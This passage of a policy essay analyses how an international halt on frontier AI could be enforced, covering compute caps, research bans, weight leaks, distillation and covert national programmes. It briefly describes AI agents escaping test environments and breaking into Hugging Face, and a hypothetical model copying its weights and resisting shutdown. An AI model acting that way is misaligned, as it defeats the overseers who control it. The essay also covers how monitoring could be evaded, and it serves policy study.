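An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work, or help others do it. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The body could extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they began to look dangerous.

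A ban is more practical because few people do this work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and say it is commonly believed that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to progress at the frontier. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. American and Chinese officials could regularly interview a few thousand researchers, and a government that recruited many of the best for a secret project would have trouble hiding their absence. Officials could not regularly interview tens of millions of people, so the ban depends on the few hundred being hard to replace. They seem unlikely to stay hard to replace for several decades, since students can learn what they know now.

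Interviews are only one of the proposed checks. Inspectors would track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble banned research. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum. The treaty permits medium-sized training runs that use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would examine these runs. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This is probably the strongest check because it does not depend on anyone's honesty, but it works only if the new method is used in a monitored data centre.

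There are precedents for controlling knowledge. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre offered former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs. But nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large plants, whereas a researcher can test some AI ideas on a few chips.

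The ban would considerably hinder science. An improvement in training may help both medical and general-purpose models, so officials would have to rule on research whose uses nobody can foresee. Researchers would have to report accidental discoveries, and cautious universities might avoid whole subjects. A ban on publishing could also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether the halt is still necessary. Officials with access to the secret results would have to ask everyone else to trust them, perhaps for decades.

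### Should the research be public?

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to secrecy. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that its second principle, after buying time, is total research transparency, under which AI projects stop keeping secrets from one another. Roughly speaking, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a member of METR's staff, everyone could see what any AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Only the weights, customers' data and a few other sensitive items would stay protected.

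Planned Obsolescence supports the idea with METR's experience of assessing risks at several AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could redact their answers. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. If the research were open, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about, and researchers at rival companies could point out broken rules at once. The blog concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

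The main objection came from a critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, who warned that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research and security clearances for those allowed to see it. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits on speech would probably worsen public judgment of AI risks, but was open to them if governments had the will and could reduce the harm. The critic accepted that secrecy might also lead other governments to spend more on their own research.

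According to the plan, openness should slow research, because a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy immediately. It may not, because openness could help companies recruit researchers, who like to publish, and being first can still be profitable. According to one participant, one of the plan's authors has since agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

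Another participant doubted that regulators could do this well and gave an example of how they might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and academics notice that its model seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The participant did not think governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold in this way, and trusted them much more to control chips and factories.

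Keeping algorithms secret would not fully protect an agreement between the great powers. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it covertly. Secrecy could still keep the algorithm from everyone else for a while.

The case for openness is stronger under Plan A than under a strict halt. Plan A lets companies build more capable models, so outsiders need to know whether those models are safe. Under a strict halt nobody is supposed to build them, and a published training shortcut helps every possible violator, which shortens the time the cap can hold. Inspectors' enforcement methods and findings could still be published under a strict halt, while new training methods are kept secret.

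### When AI does the research

Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. A government could then staff a secret laboratory with thousands of copies of one capable model. Interviews and employment checks would not expose it, because no well-known researchers would have left their jobs to work there.

Inspectors would have to find out what existing models are doing, which is harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their work to bring superintelligence much closer.

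That has been changing quickly. By late 2025, as Scher and colleagues note, some big technology companies already credited AI with a substantial fraction of their code. In 2026 AI helps to develop its own successors, which is why Anthropic's 14-day wait causes any delay. Forecasters expect much more automation within a few years. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder is mid-2028, and METR's simpler model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. A halt that begins in the 2030s may well have to deal from its first day with AIs that do research.

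Limits on chips would still restrain automated researchers. They need computing power to think as well as to run experiments, so a shortage would slow them more than it would slow humans. The forecaster who expected a fivefold cut in computing power to halve the speed of human research expected the same cut to make fully automated research about 3.5 times slower. By the same rule, the 25-fold cut that would slow human researchers fourfold would slow automated ones about twelvefold.

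But automated research would start from a much higher speed. In the AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labour can make research up to 15 times as fast before the lack of experiments stops further gains. If that much speedup were still possible during a halt, it would more than cancel a fourfold slowdown. The limit would probably be lower with few chips, since a shortage of experiments would hold research back sooner. Even so, once AI can do the research, stopping the human experts from working is no longer enough to ensure that algorithms advance slowly.

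### Could limits on compute alone buy 15 to 30 years?

A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years "in many worlds". The participant's proposal, Plan A*, keeps much of Plan A, but governments would make chips scarce and rely on the scarcity to slow algorithmic progress, instead of building many new data centres and restricting research directly.

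This is a personal judgment, and the discussion gives no calculation for it. For the cap in the standard example to last 15 years, g must average no more than 1.58, and for it to last 30 years, no more than 1.26. If g is normally 3, research has to slow to 42% of its usual speed for the cap to last 15 years, and to 21% for it to last 30. If g is normally 10, research has to slow to 20% for 15 years and 10% for 30.

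The lower figure is therefore plausible if g is near 3 and the restrictions start early. The upper figure requires either a deep cut in the chips that researchers already have or ideas that become scarce quickly. Both figures assume that no sudden invention uses up the margin, that AI does not take over the research in the meantime, and that governments can keep chips scarce for the whole period. Without China's cooperation, export controls might keep chips scarce for only five to ten years.

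Others expect a smaller effect. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures calculation guessed that even a worldwide end to processor production would stretch the time left by a factor of only 1.3 to 3. By that guess, a cap that would otherwise last 6.3 years would last 8 to 19 years.

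## How far do model weights and know-how spread during a halt?

Limits on chips and research can stop people from training new models, but they do much less about models that already exist, so Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous one.

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors must check that even these small clusters either aren't used for forbidden work, such as AI research or making biological weapons, or run only approved models.

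Models may also become dangerous earlier than it seems. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automates AI research would qualify while still looking like a useful product, which Barnett expects would make developers especially tempted to build one.

Frontier models are small enough to copy easily. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, but its files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They fit on a portable drive and take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder. A user on its download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*) puts the practical minimum at eight Nvidia B300 chips, and the website Noqta quotes Moonshot as recommending 64 or more chips for a commercial service.

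Even so, K3 could run on an unmonitored cluster, which the draft treaty allows to have computing power equivalent to up to 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, slightly too little for K3, but 16 of Nvidia's H200s have about 2.3 terabytes and calculate no faster, so they stay within the limit. The memory limit that Barnett suggests as a defence against distributed training would also help keep K3 off unmonitored clusters.

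### Open release

Weights spread fastest when a developer publishes them. Willison reports that seven companies were already selling access to K3 on the day Moonshot released the model's weights. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that users had by then downloaded Chinese open-weight language models more than 10 billion times. Many of those downloads were probably repeated or automated, but nobody could take back even a few thousand copies.

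How far open models trail the best closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI's general index puts the average gap at four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap in hacking ability of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, so the private-test figure is probably more accurate.

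In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. These were newer, smaller models rather than the old frontier models, so during a halt, frontier ability would reach home computers only if somebody trained small models to match it.

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer monitor the model's users, fix its safeguards or withdraw it. Users can also remove the safeguards, and AISI reports that these safeguards hardly hindered its tests.

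Governments can easily stop future releases, however, because only a few companies publish models this strong. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technical obstacle to limiting open release and consider such limits essential to most plans for a halt. But a ban on new releases would not remove the copies people already have.

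### Theft and leaks

The best models are still closed, so their spread depends on how well companies guard them. Parrack warns that frontier laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state's spies and would probably need help. The warning is based on a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, and the laboratories' security may have improved since. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that securing weights was possible but would take significant effort. A stolen copy would be less useful if the model ran only on particular hardware or could not be retrained for dangerous purposes, but neither technique existed at the time, even as a working prototype.

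Weights can also leak when a developer shares them only with a selected group. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a small group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that they had.

A future model might also spread without human help, by finding computers to run on, copying its weights to them and resisting shutdown. Parrack describes OpenAI's agents escaping from test environments in 2026 and breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Breaking into a site is much easier than surviving on hidden servers for years. If a dangerous model could survive that way, Barnett doubts that even shutting down the global internet would be certain to stop it.

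A halt gives companies time to improve their security, which Parrack counts as an advantage of slowing down. But it also makes a stolen model valuable for longer. At the present pace, a stolen model falls behind the frontier within months, whereas during a halt it stays at the frontier until the halt ends. Thieves also have more time to succeed. A laboratory with a 5% chance of having its weights stolen each year has a 64% chance of at least one theft in 20 years.

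### Distillation

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US congressional committee.

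Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in this way. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models took only about 4 billion. On a hard science test where guessing would give 25%, R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled copy with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, so much of the ability survives in a moderately smaller model but not in a tiny one. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation lets a laboratory match a stronger rival with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

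Limits on the size of training runs would do little to prevent this. Training the 32-billion-weight copy took roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 × weights × tokens. That is less than a tenth of the threshold at which the draft treaty requires approval, and 16 H100s could complete the training in little more than a day.

Companies can make distillation harder by watching for suspicious accounts or reserving their best models for selected customers. In November 2026, tighter blocks at OpenAI and Anthropic and the new American chip rules were delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). It is unclear how much of the delay the blocks caused. Blocks offer no protection once the stronger model is open, since anyone can then generate its outputs privately.

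### Publications and people

Know-how spreads more slowly than weights but is even harder to take back. Some of it comes with open models. According to Xinhua, Moonshot published K3's weights along with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure.

Researchers can often work out how to do something once they know it is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other laboratories followed with their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

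Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs. High pay and plentiful computing power now draw many of them to the leading American companies. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A halt would end much of the work that attracts them, and a country outside the halt could invite them to continue it. Barnett points out that governments could not keep interviewing researchers who had moved to states that refuse to cooperate.

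But know-how alone isn't enough to build a frontier model. A lab that learned a rival's methods on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months for its own training run. Epoch AI also observes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could copy everything they needed to know. A country that recruited the leader's researchers would therefore still need a large number of chips, at least until algorithms improved.

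### Why nobody can prove that weights are gone

Barnett argues that if a company trained a model, realised it was dangerous and deleted every copy, other countries would have no way to confirm this. Weights are ordinary data, and training a large model normally involves keeping many copies on different chips and saving the weights repeatedly. Even perfect records of the training would not prove that nobody had taken a copy. The company would be particularly suspect, because it controls the hardware and could take a copy much more easily than an outsider.

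Barnett therefore thinks that creating such a model should at least lead to monitoring of everything the developer runs and continued surveillance in case someone tries to take the weights out. Even that may fail if someone took a copy before the surveillance began. In a halt between great powers, the suspicion that a copy exists may be as damaging as a real one, because each government would have to assume that the other had kept the model and would have a reason to keep its own.

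A hidden copy of a model's weights is harmless until somebody runs it, so controlling chips still offers some protection, though the controls would have to last as long as the copies do.

Barnett also ranks the ways in which governments could lose control of AI development by how hard it would be to recover:

| Could governments recover? | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms have improved; new methods make limits on training compute ineffective; someone has built or released a dangerous model; a model is operating on its own |
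| Difficult | Governments have lost track of existing chips or of chip production; developers can train across scattered clusters; research limits have failed; society depends on AI; power has shifted among states |
| Possible | Someone has fooled the devices that monitor chips; AI companies have gained political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

These are one researcher's judgments, but the order makes sense. Most of the losses in the first row involve losing control of information. Weights and algorithms, unlike chips, do not wear out, and copying them costs almost nothing. Governments can later correct mistakes in inspections or enforcement, but they have to prevent every dangerous release.

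### What efficiency does when the largest developers stop

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of more efficient algorithms and hardware. The access effect is that more people can afford to build a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the largest developers, can build a better model with the resources they already have. Large developers therefore usually reach new capabilities first, which gives them and their governments time to prepare before others catch up.

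When the largest developers halt, they stop using efficiency gains to build more capable models (the performance effect), but those gains still let smaller developers reach existing capabilities with less compute (the access effect). Suppose the leader uses 100 times as much training compute as a small laboratory and both know the same algorithms. If the leader stops and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year, the small laboratory can match the leader's last model after 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). If the compute needed falls to a tenth each year, it can do so after 2 years. If the halt also halves the speed of research, these times double to 8.4 and 4 years. If the leader had continued, its compute advantage would have kept it ahead.

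This calculation assumes that the small laboratory can work below the cap or in secret. If it can, a halt may change who discovers dangerous capabilities first. Without a halt, a large company would probably discover them first, and a government might hear of it before many others made the same discovery. After years of a halt, a small group that doesn't want to tell anyone might discover them first.

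A halt helps defenders prepare for known dangers. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses before the same hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. Defenders now have a few months before the next generation of models arrives. During a halt, they could spend years preparing for the abilities of one generation, as long as nobody secretly trains a stronger one.

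### What limits the damage

Once the leader stops, its rivals soon have nothing new to copy. Epoch AI points out that distillation and imitation mainly help a laboratory catch up, and that overtaking rivals requires innovating faster than they do. If the leader's last model is safe, the halt can continue even if everyone eventually has a copy. How long it holds then depends on how quickly others can develop better models on their own.

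They may find this harder as the halt goes on, because some knowledge disappears when people stop using it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on judgment learned by working with experienced designers. If a generation stopped designing weapons, much of that skill would be lost. In the 2000s American engineers had trouble remaking Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because the government had kept few records of how to make it and nearly all the experts had retired or left.

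Training a frontier model probably requires similar judgment, for example about which experiments to trust or what to do when a large run goes wrong. Teams that dispersed for 15 years would lose some of it. But AI developers leave behind far more than the makers of Fogbank did, including code, published reports and the models themselves. A new team could learn much of what the old one knew from a model that can already write training software and help with AI research. Lost skill would therefore delay a new project less than the nuclear cases suggest, perhaps by months rather than years.

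Old models may also become more dangerous with further training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and released it about three months after publishing K3's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for K3. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, but a version trained with that material scored only modestly higher, at 90.5%. Anyone with K3's weights and enough chips could try something similar.

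For a halt to hold, the strongest model already in circulation has to be well below the danger level. If the danger level is 10^27 FLOP and improvements after pretraining are equivalent to 30 times more training compute, as some single improvements have been, an open model trained with more than about 3 × 10^25 FLOP could become dangerous without another large training run. Governments can't reduce a released model's capability later the way they can lower a compute cap, so they would have to limit open releases before the halt begins.

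## Could a secret programme outlast the halt?

Even if no dangerous model is in circulation when a halt begins, somebody may build one in a covert programme, meaning AI development hidden from whoever enforces or verifies the halt. To break the halt, the programme has to reach the danger level before anyone finds and stops it. Its success depends on how long it needs as well as how long it can hide, so a programme that could hide for fifteen years will probably still fail if it needs thirty.

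### How many chips could stay hidden

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project's research for Plan A. Astral Codex Ten reports that the American and Chinese governments could find 98.5% of existing chips under the plan. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and officials would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The article also applies the same percentage to China's chips alone, which is a much stronger claim.

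The 98.5% figure seems to come from an estimate that a participant quoted in another online discussion. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments are competent. The forecasters are 80% confident that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5% looks like the share left after subtracting the pessimistic end of that range, rounded.

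ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), out of about 20 million worldwide. If China's share stays the same, 1.4% of the world's chips would equal about a tenth of China's. Inspectors who had found 98.5% of the world's chips might therefore have found only nine-tenths of China's.

The participant also gave the forecasters' median estimate of the hidden stock, 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply from the project's side pointed out that this is what China might manage to divert, before allowing for inspectors finding it later. The AI Futures Project expects the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5 million would be 0.75% of them. In the branch of its scenario where China cheats, the covert programme has about 500,000. Because the world's stock is growing, the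 same share means more hidden chips if the deal comes later, and 0.75% of today's stock would be only 150,000.

Outsiders currently miss many of the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. Intelligence agencies may know more, and under a deal China would have to declare these chips and let inspectors count them. But if the American government relied on sales records alone, it would probably miss far more than 1.5% of China's chips.

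### What the hidden chips could do

The table converts three possible hidden stocks of chips into training compute, again assuming the chips run at half speed. The last two columns show how long the programme would have to wait for the danger level to fall from 10^30 FLOP to the amount of compute it can do in one year. A g of 3 represents a programme that benefits from everyone's discoveries at the normal pace, and a g of 1.32 represents one that has to find its own algorithms at a quarter of that pace.

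| Hidden H100-equivalents | Compute per year (FLOP) | Time to reach the 10^24 cap | Time for a run of 10^27 | Wait if D = 10^30, g = 3 | Wait if D = 10^30, g = 1.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42,000 (1.5% of China's present stock) | 6.6 × 10^26 | 13 hours | 18 months | 6.7 years | 27 years |
| 500,000 | 7.9 × 10^27 | 67 minutes | 46 days | 4.4 years | 18 years |
| 1.5 million | 2.4 × 10^28 | 22 minutes | 15 days | 3.4 years | 14 years |

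Any of these chip stocks could reach the draft treaty's cap within a day, and the largest could do so about 24,000 times a year. If the danger level is 10^27 FLOP, a covert programme with either of the larger stocks needs only weeks of computing, so the halt depends on finding the chips almost immediately. If the danger level is 10^30 FLOP, the time needed depends much more on whether the programme can use other people's algorithms than on whether it has 500,000 chips or 1.5 million.

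The waits in the last column are also much longer than the five years or so that chips may last, so a programme that cannot replace its chips will lose most of its computing power before it is ready. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan suggests that hidden stocks may also shrink because new officials disapprove of the programme, someone leaks it, or owners are tempted to sell their chips in a government buyback.

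The AI Futures Project expects a covert programme to be slow mainly because research needs chips. In a reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone speaking for the modelling team said the programme would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. One reader of the scenario was baffled that China would need more than ten years to do what had been one year's work at the frontier. Another forecaster's rules of thumb for cuts in computing power may explain the difference. Under these rules, a thirtyfold cut would slow human researchers about fourfold and automated ones about fourteenfold, so a year's work would take between 4 and 14 years. This is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's report of somewhat more than a decade.

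A covert programme would be faster if it copied the algorithms that Plan A makes companies publish. This risk is a main reason the plan favours making progress with more chips. The programme's operators would also want to use the expert-level models that are legal under the plan, but inspectors would monitor what those models do.

A strict halt leaves a secret programme less new work to copy, but any progress the programme makes puts it ahead of everyone else. One of the plan's authors imagines a programme with 100,000 chips that has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient by 2040. In this scenario, the programme is a few years from automating AI research while negotiations over how to restart legal development drag on.

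A sudden discovery could shorten all these times. By one common estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100 chip. Critics therefore ask what would happen if a covert programme found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. The modelling team answers that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and that discoveries which work with far less computing power than the frontier uses are rare. That is a good reason not to expect such a discovery in any given year, but it is less reassuring over a twenty-year halt.

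### How inspectors would look for it

Large sites are easier to detect because they use so much power. An H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 500,000 of them need about 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but satellites can still photograph a site this big while builders are installing its power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 42,000 H100s draws about 60 megawatts and looks like an ordinary commercial data centre, so someone has to go inside to learn what it does. A cluster of 16 draws about 22 kilowatts, far less than a supermarket, so satellites and electricity meters are not much help in finding it.

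For this reason, and because developers can spread training over many sites, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Inspectors would count chips as they leave the factory or in existing data centres, then use cameras and return visits to check that none are removed. Governments could begin this immediately if they gave each other access. Future chips might also make it possible to check their location remotely. Servers in known places would time how quickly a chip responds, which limits how far away it can be. But this method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, and today's chips probably need better protection against that.

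Trade records help to find chips that have already left the factory. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough for roughly 430 H100s, or less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. A government with access to companies' own books should do much better. But trade records become less useful once ordinary hardware is enough for a dangerous project, because buying graphics cards is then no longer suspicious. Astral Codex Ten puts that point at academic-grade hardware. After that, neither government could be confident that the other had no dangerous project.

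Inspectors must also check what the chips they have found are being used for. A data centre can keep a register of its work, and inspectors can rerun some of the jobs and calculate whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. A site with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year, so a run of 10^24 would take only 0.06% of its time. One reader of Plan A quotes a target of 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of computing power has been verified. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 0.1% would be 200,000 of them, almost half as much as the covert programme has in the scenario.

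Detection through whistleblowers, interviews and spies depends on how many people know the secret, so it loses less effectiveness than other methods as a programme needs less hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. If each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking each year, a programme with 1,000 staff has a 63% chance of exposure per year, compared with 18% for one with 200 staff and 2% for one with 20. A covert programme may need only 20 people if AI systems can do most of the research.

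Many of these methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they describe still needed years of research and development. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the AI Futures Project itself lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet the project's scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Kokotajlo is more optimistic. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars. Money is probably not the obstacle, but testing equipment against a state that wants to defeat it takes time. A reader of the plan notes that nuclear arms control took about twenty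 years to achieve real verification, for a technology that barely changed.

Friedman also disputes that such a system would be "trustless", as Plan A's supporters describe it. Each government would still have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. This is a fair criticism of the word, but it doesn't show that verification would fail. Arms-control inspectors have worked with imperfect trust before, and a government can limit the damage from misplaced trust by using several independent verification methods.

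### What secret weapons programmes suggest

States have hidden large weapons programmes for years, some of them while inspectors were in the country.

| Programme | Time hidden | How outsiders found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, after the 1972 ban | About 17 years | A senior scientist defected in 1989 | Russia admitted the programme in 1992, but kept its military laboratories closed |
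| Iraqi nuclear weapons | About 9 years, to 1991 | Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Iranian enrichment, including the Natanz plant | About 17 years, to 2002 | An exile group named the site | Talks, sanctions, a 2015 agreement and bombing in 2025 |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | About 3 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence agencies found it | The same |

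The Soviet biological weapons programme expanded after Moscow signed the treaty that banned it, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists debated this explanation for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its laboratories, defected to Britain.

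The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq during the 1980s, but only the sites and materials that Iraq had declared, and it reported no violations while Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium. After the 1991 war, inspectors had far wider powers, and a defector helped them learn where to look, but Iraq still denied having an offensive biological programme until 1995. Inspectors helped to expose that programme when they discovered from trade records that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use.

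Iran began its centrifuge work in 1985. After the exile group identified the Natanz site, inspectors took dust samples there and found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Fordow stayed secret for a much shorter time, probably because foreign agencies were by then watching Iran closely. A country already under suspicion has a harder time hiding a second site.

Together, the four programmes stayed hidden for about 46 years and all four were discovered, which implies a detection chance of roughly 9% a year. This estimate is very rough and leaves out any programme that was never found, so the true rate may be lower.

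A halt might do better than this, because none of these states faced anything like the inspections in the MIRI draft. A big AI programme also depends on chips that wear out and are made in a few factories, and it needs a great deal of power until its algorithms improve.

In other ways AI is harder to police. A forbidden training run leaves no uranium dust and causes no anthrax outbreak, and it uses the same machines as legal work. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability also falls by a factor of three every year, while the equipment needed to enrich uranium for a bomb has not shrunk at that rate. The Soviet case suggests that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an insider talking is too high a guess for a closed state, since tens of thousands of people worked in the programme for well over a decade before a senior one defected. The world had time to react to Iran, which had not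 built a bomb more than twenty years after its exposure, but if a covert AI programme has already produced a superintelligence by the time it is discovered, it may be too late to respond.

### The odds of staying hidden

If the chance of detection is p every year, a programme stays hidden for n years with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of detection | Hidden for 5 years | For 10 years | For 20 years |
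|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (the rough historical rate) | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 40% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost zero |

If the chance of detection is 20% a year, a programme that needs ten years has about a one in nine chance of staying hidden long enough, and one that needs five years has a one in three chance. Better algorithms help a covert programme by reducing the time it needs and by making its sites smaller and harder to find. The risk also rises with the number of programmes. If three countries each run one independently, the chance that at least one stays hidden for ten years is 29%.

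The modelling team estimates that a covert programme has about a 10% chance of matching top human experts, undetected, before 2040, which is close to the 11% in the table. Spread over ten years, that is a hazard of about 1% a year, which alone is almost the maximum total risk a halt can face and still have a 90% chance of lasting that long. The team is more worried that the deal will dissolve or badly weaken, which it considers about five times as likely over the same period.

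The supporter of dismantling the chip industry is more confident, putting the chance that espionage would uncover a covert programme at over 70%, but doesn't give a period. If the period is ten years, that is about 11% a year, not much above the historical rate.

These odds matter only if states would want to cheat. The AI Futures Project argues that a covert programme with less than a 10% chance of success isn't worth attempting. A reader of its blog objects that China gains from the deal because it slows America down, so China could sign, cheat and be better off even if its programme never succeeds. Whether China would be better off depends on what happens to a government that gets caught.

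### When detection changes nothing

In 1990 the American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about the Soviet biological weapons programme. They did so privately to avoid weakening him, and parts of the programme continued for at least another two years. Iran kept enriching uranium, with interruptions, for 23 years after its Natanz site was exposed, and the 2025 bombing came only after sanctions and an agreement had failed to settle the matter. Discovery led promptly to the end of a programme only in Iraq, which had just lost a war.

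If only half of all discoveries lead to the end of a covert programme, a 20% yearly chance of detection means only a 10% yearly chance of being shut down. The programme's chance of surviving ten years is then 35%, compared with 11% if every discovery ended it. A weak response also encourages other governments to start their own programmes, since they can see that the penalty is small.

Plan A covers detection more fully than response. One critic of the AI Futures Project's deal objects that it details how to make computing power visible but has no procedures for making decisions. Somebody would have to decide whether missing chips are a clerical error or the beginning of a violation. The forecasters' range for hidden chips also includes only what China could divert without leaving "unambiguous" evidence. American officials might have strong suspicions well before the evidence became unambiguous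 and be unable to persuade their allies, as with Sverdlovsk.

Governments have reason to hesitate before acting on a suspicion, because it can be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because it believed Iraq still had secret weapons programmes, and afterwards found no active ones. If the chance of a serious false alarm is 5% a year, a twenty-year halt has a 64% chance of facing at least one. If a government bombed its rival over a false alarm, the halt would probably end even though nobody had broken it.

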